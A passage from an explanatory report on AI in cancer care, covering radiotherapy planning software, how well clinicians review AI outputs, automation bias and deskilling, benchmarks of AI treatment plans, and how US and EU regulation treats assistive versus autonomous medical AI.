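Software without other safeguards has also harmed radiotherapy patients. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

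Earlier Therac models used software mainly to make manual operation more convenient. The Therac-25's software controlled everything, and Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the manufacturer removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the machine from firing in an unsafe state. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error involved in deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the harm.

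So the Therac-20's record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together, not about the software alone.

Correcting the software one flaw at a time didn't make the Therac-25 safe. The eventual repairs included a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software does. Leveson and Turner also point out that some conveniences, such as not having to re-enter a patient's prescription after making a mistake, had made the machine more dangerous.

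### Machine-made plans for real patients

In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto published a study in *Nature Medicine* of software that plans treatment for prostate cancer. Temerty Medicine's *AI Outperforms Humans in Creating Cancer Treatments* (2021) reports that the software compared each new patient with 99 earlier ones and inferred a plan from the most similar. Oncologists then chose between this plan and one made by a person, without knowing which was which. They considered 89% of the software's plans acceptable and preferred the software's plan in 72% of comparisons.

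The 72% combines results from two groups of patients. Oncologists chose the machine's plan 83% of the time for patients who had already finished treatment, when the choice had no consequences. They chose it 61% of the time for patients who were about to start treatment and would receive the chosen plan.

UroToday's *Clinical Integration of Machine Learning for Curative-Intent Radiation Treatment* (2022), which reports a talk by McIntosh's colleague Alejandro Berlin, gives 50 patients in each group. If each patient counts once, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in 70. The share of acceptable machine plans stayed at about 90%, so the software had not got worse. Seven oncologists judged the first group and nine judged the second, which may explain part of the gap. But the most likely explanation is that the oncologists chose more cautiously when a patient's treatment depended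 on their choice.

That caution may have led oncologists to reject better plans for some patients. According to Berlin's figures, when the machine's plan was better, oncologists chose it 92% of the time in the simulation but only 71% of the time for real patients. The difference also suggests that findings from other tests in which no patient's care is at stake, such as the high ratings clinicians gave OncoBrain's treatment plans for invented patients, may not hold in practice.

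The software cut the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47, and the hospital adopted it. Berlin reported in 2022 that oncologists were choosing machine plans about 80% of the time in routine use. Building the software took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. McIntosh and another study leader receive royalties from a company that sells radiotherapy software.

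### Would a physicist notice a wrong margin?

Newer systems draw the outlines and plan the beams in one run. One is the Radiation Planning Assistant, which MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed for clinics in poorer countries with few specialists. The ARCHERY trial tested it with more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that the tool planned treatment to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancers and 85% of prostate cancers.

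ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), the trial's registration, specifies that local teams treated every patient with their own manual plans, not AI plans. The results therefore measure plan quality, not survival or side effects. A clinic can't know in advance which 15% of prostate plans will fall short, so it would have to review them all.

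Such a review can easily miss mistakes people make when instructing the software. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested this with a prototype of the same system. They produced 20 prostate plans and deliberately entered a wrong dose or margin in five, for example 66 gray instead of 60, or a margin of 3 mm all round instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. Five physicists then reviewed the plans as they normally would.

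The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms about correct ones. They did much worse on margins. Two never commented on margins and so missed all four errors, including two where the outline's label included the words "NonStandardMargin". The other three caught all four but also objected to 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct plans, and colleagues will soon stop listening to a physicist who objects to nearly every plan.

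The errors were hard to see because each plan met its dose goals for the target the software had been given, but that target had the wrong margin. When measured against the correct margin, the median dose covering 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, just below the required 57.

All five physicists worked at one hospital and were shown few planted errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. They also couldn't see the form on which the user had entered the margin. Court and colleagues withheld it because they expect many reviewers not to read such documents, but a clinic that required reviewers to read it would probably catch more errors.

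### The MIM Contour clearance

On 27 March, the FDA (2026) cleared the latest version of Contour ProtégéAI+, software from GE HealthCare's MIM business that outlines organs and other normal structures. It is not for detecting or outlining tumours. GE HealthCare (2026) emphasises that the software starts outlining automatically and can send its results directly to a planning system, but the clearance requires users to review the results and edit them if necessary.

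The company tested two new models, for brain MRI and CT of the male pelvis, on images from 189 patients at seven institutions. An organ qualified if its outlines passed two of three tests. The first two compared the outlines with experts' outlines, one by overlap and one by distance, and the software passed if it was noninferior to an older automatic method. The third required an average user rating of at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means the outline needs minor edits but still saves time over starting from scratch.

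The optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes cross, got a user rating of only 2.6 but qualified on the other two tests. The left cochlea, in the inner ear, had an overlap of just 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet users rated it 4.75. A shift of a millimetre or two can drastically lower the overlap for such a tiny organ. These standards make sense for a first draft that a clinician will correct, but would be far too weak for outlines that go straight into treatment.

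The clearance also includes a plan for future changes. The company can add models for other parts of the body, or retrain existing ones, without a new application if they pass tests that the FDA has already agreed to. Models for new organs, for example, must meet an overlap threshold of 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, depending on the organ's size. A retrained model must also be noninferior to the latest release. Several releases in a row could each be slightly worse than the last and still pass that comparison, although the other thresholds limit the total decline. Hospitals receive notes on each update's changes and known problems, then decide whether to install it.

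### Planning while the patient waits on the table

A plan made two weeks ago may no longer fit if the patient's bladder is fuller today. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the team revises the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. *CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* describes one such process. The machine takes a new scan, AI outlines the organs that affect the target's position, and an oncologist corrects the outlines. The software then offers the original plan, recalculated for today's anatomy, and a newly optimised one.

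After someone has chosen a plan, a second program checks the dose and another scan shows whether anything has moved. *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* reports that the whole adaptive process takes 15 to 30 minutes. The bladder keeps filling during that time, so a slower, more careful review can make the plan less accurate.

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems now on the market require a clinician to approve the outlines, and both a physician and a physicist to approve the new plan. Traditionally an oncologist attended every session, but some hospitals have delegated much of this work. In *Early Experience Comparing Reduced Planning Target Volume Margins*, the doctor attended one treatment a week and reviewed the others afterwards, while physicists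 edited the outlines and chose the plan. *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* describes a similar arrangement for lung cancer in which, as a safeguard, only a doctor may redraw the target.

Radiation therapists may also be able to do the outlining. In the pilot study *Feasibility of Therapist‐Driven MR‐Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Disease*, by Moreira, Li and colleagues, trained therapists were as accurate as oncologists. In all of these arrangements, a person still approves the plan before the beam goes on. A doctor who reviews the session later can't undo the dose but can correct the remaining sessions.

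Quick corrections leave much of the software's error in place. Guberina and colleagues gave 13 physicians algorithm-drawn target outlines for bladder cancer and about ten minutes to correct each case. The researchers examined places where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed where the outline should be. On average, about 70% of the algorithm's error remained after the physician's correction. The best physician left 43%, and the least effective removed none. This could be automation bias, but a physician who can't see the boundary clearly may also have good reason to move the line only part of the way.

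The effect on the dose depends on the margin. With a 3 mm margin, 5 of the 13 test areas would have received too little radiation before correction, and 3 would have after it. With a 7 mm margin, only 1 would have received too little after correction. A wide margin therefore helps protect patients when reviewers miss errors, but it also exposes more healthy tissue, which adaptive treatment is meant to avoid. The test areas were small and chosen because they were difficult, and errors that fall in different places each day partly even out over a course of treatment.

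### Can a dose check replace a signature?

People can't spot a faulty dose calculation by looking at a plan, so hospitals already rely on independent checks. In *Clinical Workflow of Spine Stereotactic Radiotherapy and Radiosurgery*, staff deliver each plan to a plastic cylinder with 977 radiation detectors and compare the measured dose with the calculated one. A second program can also recalculate the dose. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* explains that this can catch errors that a uniform cylinder misses, because a body contains bone and air as well as soft tissue.

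Such checks are necessary. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites audits in which hospitals irradiated a model of a head and neck. Only 81.6% passed between 2001 and 2011. In a later analysis of such audits, calculation errors affected 68% of the failures. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff recalculate the dose instead of measuring it, because they can't put a measuring cylinder on the table while the patient is lying there.

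Dose checks could therefore take over more of the physicist's work, but they only establish that the machine will deliver the planned dose to the outlined area. A plan with a 3 mm margin would pass even if the margin should have been 6 mm. The second program may also use the same inputs as the first. In *Adaptive‐driven CT simulation‐free multi‐fraction SBRT radiotherapy*, both use the same synthetic CT image, which software makes by warping an earlier scan to fit the patient's anatomy on the day of treatment. A physicist has to check that image, because if it is wrong, both calculations can give the same wrong dose.

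Software could check some of the inputs too. Court and colleagues suggest default margins for each hospital, an alert when a user changes them, and an automatic check of the margins in the finished plan. They haven't tested these ideas yet, but comparing a margin with a standard value is easy for a computer, and the physicists in their study did it badly by hand.

Approval of the target itself is much harder to automate. The target includes tissue that looks normal on the scan, so a second outlining program has no visible edge to check against. The oncologist also has to decide how much risk to the bladder or rectum is acceptable for a better chance of controlling the cancer, and two patients with identical scans may want different trade-offs.

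## Does a doctor's review make AI safer?

A doctor's approval protects patients only if the doctor catches the AI's errors without overruling too many of its correct answers. The physicists who reviewed radiotherapy plans sometimes missed wrong margins and objected to correct ones. In experiments, when an AI was wrong, radiologists were right far less often after seeing its answer than when they worked alone. Generalist physicians in a trial left out good advice that the AI had given them. Review still helps when an AI makes many mistakes, but it helps less as the AI improves, and a good enough AI may do better without it.

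### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

As in the earlier review rule, e is the share of the AI's outputs with a harmful error, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Let w now be the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of cases with a harmful error is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The errors left after review are the AI errors the reviewer misses plus the correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review lowers the total only if the AI's error rate, e, is above w / (c + w), where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and w is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The table shows a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and overturns 1% of its correct outputs.

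| AI's error rate | AI errors that get through | Errors the reviewer adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but her review removes two-fifths of a mediocre AI's errors, makes almost no difference to a better AI's, and more than doubles the best AI's. If the AI were perfect, her mistakes would still produce a 1% error rate.

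A doctor who always ignored the AI would make as many errors as without it, and one who always accepted its answer would make as many as the AI. To make fewer errors than both the AI and an unaided doctor, a doctor has to know when to disagree with the AI, which is a different skill from diagnosing patients.

The formula counts all errors as equally harmful, but they often aren't. In the mammograms that PRAIM's software tagged as normal, radiologists' false alarms far outnumbered the cancers they found, but each false alarm did much less harm than a missed cancer would have.

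### Mammograms with a wrong answer attached

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how much it affects radiologists. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers presented the suggestions as an AI system's, but had chosen which ones would be wrong. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

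The last column of the table applies the formula to those 40 mammograms. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
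| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

A radiologist who accepted every AI suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. The first two groups were wrong more often than that, and the very experienced radiologists were wrong only slightly less often. At these rates, review by the inexperienced group would reduce errors only if more than half of the AI's suggestions were wrong.

The radiologists accepted too many of the AI's incorrect suggestions, but they also rejected about a fifth of its correct ones.

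These figures overstate the danger to patients, because a wrong category doesn't always change what happens next. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both mean a return to routine screening. The experiment also can't show how the participants would have done without a suggestion, because every mammogram came with one.

*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, includes that comparison. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

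In the 14 cases where the software missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. At those rates, a radiologist in the hypothetical screening programme would notice about 57 of the 80 low-scoring cancers when reading without AI and about 31 when reading with it.

Readers did better with AI, however, on the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked. They correctly gave the all-clear 21% of the time without AI and 39% with it. In one of these cases, the software's marks had scores of only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the drop in sensitivity.

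Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked slightly less at the cases with missed cancers when they had the software (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without it). That difference is too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity, so readers probably looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them.

The strength of the effect varies between studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

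Radiologists can still do better with AI overall, because these test sets contain far more AI errors than they would see in a clinic. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half from women with cancer, and were better at telling the two groups apart with AI support.

A rough calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose software marks 90 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists find 80% of those 90 and 71% of the other 10, or 79 cancers in total. With it, they find 90% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the unmarked ones, or 85 in total. The 80% and 90% are invented, but the example shows how AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them worse at finding the ones it misses. If radiologists could use the marks and still find 71% of the unmarked cancers, they would find 88.

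### Does using AI make doctors worse without it?

Unlike automation bias, which affects doctors while the AI is switched on, deskilling is a loss of ability that remains after it is switched off. Deskilling would gradually lower c and weaken safeguards such as Vara's, which hands all mammograms back to radiologists when its software fails a check.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in detail by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that points out polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

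The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

But something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear how all the later patients came to have a colonoscopy without AI, so the two periods may have included different kinds of patients. The study also lacks data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist inspects the bowel while drawing the instrument out. If endoscopists were busier in the later period and hurried, they would have found fewer polyps even without deskilling. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor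 of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

Women made up 62% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones. Men have more adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. After adjusting for sex and age, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

It isn't clear how much harm the drop would do. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found 6 cancers in the first period and 8 in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they give no sign that endoscopists had begun to overlook the most dangerous growths.

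Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, so a change of habit seems more likely. In a set of letters about the study, two Israeli gastroenterologists cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, as if waiting for it to mark polyps. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps may spend more on other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

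Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question. They also raised the possibility that some endoscopists in the trials of AI had become worse at working without it, which would make AI's benefit look larger than it is. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If unaided detection had fallen in every trial by as much as it did in the Polish study, that drop would account for most of the eight-percentage-point difference.

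An American study makes that extreme case less plausible. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the veterans' health system, where 42 facilities had the software and 97 did not. AI raised detection for endoscopists at every skill level. The comparison was with other facilities, so any deskilling at the 42 would not have lowered the control group's detection rate.

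The most direct evidence against deskilling comes from Okumura and colleagues, who followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years and matched more than 4,700 colonoscopies. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who initially found adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better, even without the software, while those who found fewer stayed about the same. The study team included developers of the software, and none of the endoscopists were beginners, who may be most at risk of deskilling.

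Deskilling is a reasonable worry, but only one study suggests that it happens, and a longer study found evidence against it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, which sounds sensible. However, the Polish centres were already using AI only on some days, so if the software did cause the drop there, working without it part of the time was not enough to prevent it.

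### Doctors, AI and the two together

A treatment plan involves many judgements, unlike reading a scan, which usually involves one main judgement. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested AI on whole management plans in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), and the latest version, from 2026, adds a randomised trial with doctors.

The NOHARM benchmark has 1,100 tasks in ten specialties. They consist of 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each case that change details that shouldn't affect the advice. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1, or leaving out one rated 9, counts as a severe error only if all three doctors agreed on its severity.

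Oncology isn't one of the ten specialties, and most of the cases are puzzling outpatient problems rather than decisions about cancer treatment. One allergy case, though, involved a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma who had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested trying nivolumab again with a slower infusion and other drugs to prevent a reaction.

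Across the 20 language models and four clinical search tools in the main analysis, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which base their answers on medical articles and guidelines, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the systems.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Omissions are harder to catch in review than other errors. A doctor can question a dangerous drug that appears in a plan, but she has to think of a missing test herself, and the plan can look just as thorough without it.

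Some of these omissions may be less serious than "severe error" suggests, because the automatic marker often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange even if the consultation note didn't mention it. The percentages describe possible harm if someone followed the plan and did nothing else, so they can't be used to estimate e in a hospital.

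In the randomised trial, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The main score rewards appropriate actions and penalises inappropriate or missing ones, with the most dangerous errors counting most.

| Who made the plan | Result |
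|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | Lowest score |
| Doctors with AI | Modestly higher |
| AI alone | Many systems scored higher than doctors with AI |
| Doctors' plans plus everything GPT-5.4 had suggested to them | Higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 as they used it |

The last row was calculated, since no doctor worked that way. It suggests that doctors and AI omitted different things. GPT-5.4 often gave doctors an appropriate recommendation that they then left out of their plans, which has the same effect as overturning a correct output.

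Doctors who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Longer conversations didn't lead to better plans. Some doctors never used the AI. Those who did scored considerably higher, but they may have been better doctors or had easier cases.

The trial gives a model some advantages that it wouldn't have in a clinic. Someone had already gathered the relevant facts and written them down, and no patient could give a misleading answer or refuse a test. The scores also reward completeness, and a model can list twenty actions in seconds. Doctors had nearly the same instructions as the models, but a busy doctor may not write down every routine step. The scores exclude financial costs, so a plan with many cheap, harmless extras would seem better from its score than it would to a patient who had to attend all the appointments.

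The doctors were also generalists answering questions that would normally go to a specialist. An oncologist reviewing a cancer plan should catch more errors than a generalist would. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to AI doesn't guarantee good use of it, but much weaker evidence that an AI would choose cancer treatments better without a doctor.

Another AI model can also act as the reviewer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had models check each other's plans. Review by a model from a different company improved the score by 2.6 percentage points more than when a model checked its own work, probably because models from different companies make different mistakes. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone. A second model could check every plan before the doctor does, leaving the doctor fewer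 errors to find, though the remaining errors might be the hardest to see.

### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

While NOHARM gives a model all the information it needs at once, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an AI agent from Dresden, Heidelberg and other institutions, has to find out what is wrong with the patient. Dyke Ferber, the first author of the MIRA study, also led the work on the earlier oncology agent. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) explains that the team built a simulated emergency department from more than 500 real cases.

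The AI system MIRA questions a virtual patient, whose answers come from a real patient's records. It can then choose among more than 85,000 actions using 11 tools, including laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions and admission to hospital. MIRA diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians who worked through cases with the same tools, and The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* lists pancreatic cancer among the conditions where it did better.

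This matters for cancer because many patients first learn of a tumour in an emergency department. But a virtual patient can only provide information that a doctor once thought to ask for and record, so part of the diagnostic work was already done. Physicians in a simulation also can't examine the patient or notice that she looks ill. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the findings preliminary and sees many reasons to think they don't reflect real-world medicine.

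The study compares MIRA with physicians, so it provides some evidence about e but doesn't measure how well a physician would catch MIRA's mistakes. Jakob Kather, who led the team, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says that ultimate responsibility will always remain with physicians. That responsibility would be hard to exercise over an agent that takes dozens of steps per patient. A physician who sees only the final diagnosis can't tell whether MIRA failed to ask about weight loss, and one who checks every step may save little time.

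The Decoder also points out that MIRA runs on an outdated language model. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, which would make a reviewer's own mistakes matter more, as the table at the start of this section shows.

### Should doctors and AI divide the work?

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher in medical AI, and Topol argue in *Beyond Assistance* (2025) that radiologists and AI should often do separate jobs instead of making the same judgement together. They describe three ways to do this. The AI can go first, for example by collecting the patient's history, and leave the radiologist to interpret the images. The radiologist can interpret the images first and let the AI draft the report. Or the hospital can divide the cases, so that AI reports some alone, radiologists report others, and the two work together on the rest.

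If doctors and AI divide up the cases, reviewers neither correct the AI's errors nor overturn its correct outputs, so the error rate for the AI's cases is just e. This is better than review when e is below w / (c + w), where c is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch and w is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Suppose w is 1%. If reviewers catch 71% of the AI's errors, as the NHS readers did before they saw its marks, the AI should work alone when its error rate is below 1.4%. If they catch only 39%, as the readers did with the marks, the threshold rises to 2.5%, so automation bias strengthens the case for letting AI handle some cases alone.

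When doctors review only some cases, the weak point is how those cases are chosen. If the AI selects them by its own confidence, no doctor sees the cancers it confidently overlooks. Errors can also go uncaught when the AI goes first, because a radiologist may trust its summary of the patient's history too much. Having the radiologist go first avoids this, because she forms her opinion before the AI contributes anything, but she then has to check that the drafted report matches what she meant.

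Others would keep doctors and AI working together but change how they do it. One option is a blinded first read, in which the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI's. This should bring c back towards 71%, provided she doesn't abandon correct findings when the AI disagrees. Screening programmes that use AI as an independent second reader already do something close to this, and hold a consensus meeting to resolve disagreements. But the radiologist still reads every image in full, so this saves no time over reading alone.

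Better interfaces would cost less. Dratsch suggests showing how confident the AI is in each output, teaching users how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. But in the Nottingham experiment, readers saw no confidence score to question when a cancer scored below the software's threshold for marking it. Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set their thresholds to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. More marks take longer to check, though, and median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

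Training is the hardest remedy to judge. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, which suggests that resistance can be learned. But they had more than 15 years of experience on average, and they still gave the wrong category more often than the right one. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane argues that trainees need to do more than adopt the tools. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing", making people think before they can accept the AI's answer, but only as something that might help.

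A hospital could find out whether any of these remedies works by measuring c and w before and after introducing it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing doctors' performance separately with and without AI. To measure c, the hospital could plant known errors among ordinary cases, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. Measuring w takes longer, because someone has to follow up the patients whose doctors overruled the AI. Even a small test can be useful. Court and colleagues needed only 20 radiotherapy plans, five with planted errors, to discover that two of their five physicists never commented on margins.

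## What do law and liability allow?

Even if a hospital finds that a program does better without a human reviewer, it may have no legal right to remove the reviewer. Regulators authorise a medical product for an intended use, which is the purpose its maker states in the label, instructions and advertising. The same model can therefore be lawful as an aid to radiologists but unlawful as the sole reader of a scan. In Europe a few products are allowed to clear cases alone, but in the United States a clinician almost always reviews a cancer patient's case. If software misses a cancer, a patient whose scan was also read by a doctor can sue over that reading, but her grounds for suing are much less clear if no doctor read it.

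### One program, two legal treatments

ScreenPoint Medical sells Transpara, the program used in the Córdoba trial, as an aid for radiologists. A hospital that let it close low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist reading them would be using it outside its authorised purpose, even with the same threshold as the trial. Vara holds separate certificates for its software as a second reader and as a filter.

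Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an organisation that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's legal duties, including the duty to show that the device is safe. American law gives doctors more freedom to use an authorised device for other purposes on their own patients. Because that freedom applies to doctors treating patients, it is a weak basis for using a device without a doctor.

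Companies therefore have a reason to sell even very capable software as an aid. The maker of an aid has to show that doctors do well with it, while the maker of a filter has to show that the software does well alone. So most cancer AI is assistive partly because that is what companies have applied for. Its assistive role doesn't prove that it would fail as a sole reader.

### When American software needs no permission

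In 2016, Congress decided that some software for supporting doctors' decisions is not a medical device, so companies can sell it without the FDA's permission. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
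- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or recommends something to the professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first condition rules out most cancer AI. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images. It also counts an ordinary photograph if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A mammogram program is therefore a device even if it only marks suspicious areas and two radiologists read every image. The agency also counts a gene sequence as a pattern, which rules out software that looks for or interprets mutations in a tumour's DNA.

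But a radiologist's written report is ordinary medical information. A program that reads the words "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present" can meet the first condition, but one that finds the lesion in an image can't. This boundary is sensible because a doctor can compare a program's advice with a report much more easily than she can check how the program turned an image into a score.

Some agents for tumour boards would have both regulated and unregulated functions. If a company sold HemaGuide in the United States, the parts that read the doctors' notes, look up a guideline and explain a recommendation might qualify as unregulated decision support. The tool that classifies mutations probably wouldn't, and Ferber's earlier agent, which examined scans and tissue slides, clearly wouldn't.

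The FDA's main change in January 2026 concerned the third condition. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the FDA has removed this language, and calls the new interpretation significant but a bit confusing. The FDA still says that a specific directive fails the condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency won't enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary with a specific diagnosis, which a professional then revises and finalises. If the software also analyses the image, it remains under FDA oversight.

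In oncology, this makes the law depend on a medical judgement. If a guideline leaves only one reasonable treatment for a patient, an agent can name it. If there are three, the agent should list them. But deciding that the other two are unsuitable is often the hard part, and an agent that wrongly rules them out will present its single answer as confidently as if it were right. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for cancer, where much of the software analyses images or genetic data.

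The fourth condition comes closest to a legal definition of assistive AI. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. However, the condition is about what the maker intends the doctor to do, so software would still qualify if a busy oncologist accepted every recommendation without reviewing the reasoning.

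### Can any American cancer product act alone?

Software that fails these conditions is legal if the FDA authorises it. The agency has been willing to authorise autonomous diagnosis since 2018, when it allowed the diabetic retinopathy system. In cancer, the precedent is still AutoPap, a 1990s machine that let laboratories report some cervical smears without anyone looking at them. The FDA appears not to have authorised any current AI product for cancer to act without a clinician's review.

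A mammogram filter would face a second obstacle because federal mammography rules require every report to name the physician who interpreted the images. FDA clearance of the software would therefore not be enough. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a filter would also replace the only reader rather than one of two.

A company can't get around this by updating an aid until it becomes autonomous. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve plans for future updates, like the one in the MIM Contour clearance, but the updates should stay within the product's intended use.

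Yang and colleagues consider these plans an important advance for planned, limited changes but less suitable for software built on large general-purpose models. A company can specify in advance how accurately a retrained model must outline a bladder. It is much harder to specify what may change when a supplier replaces the language model inside a treatment agent, because the new model might be better on average but worse for a rare lymphoma.

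### Does the AI Act already require a human?

European device classes depend mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or an operation, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A notified body has to assess software in Class IIa or above. The cancer filter DERM is in Class III, but Vara's is in Class IIb, even though a missed cancer can kill.

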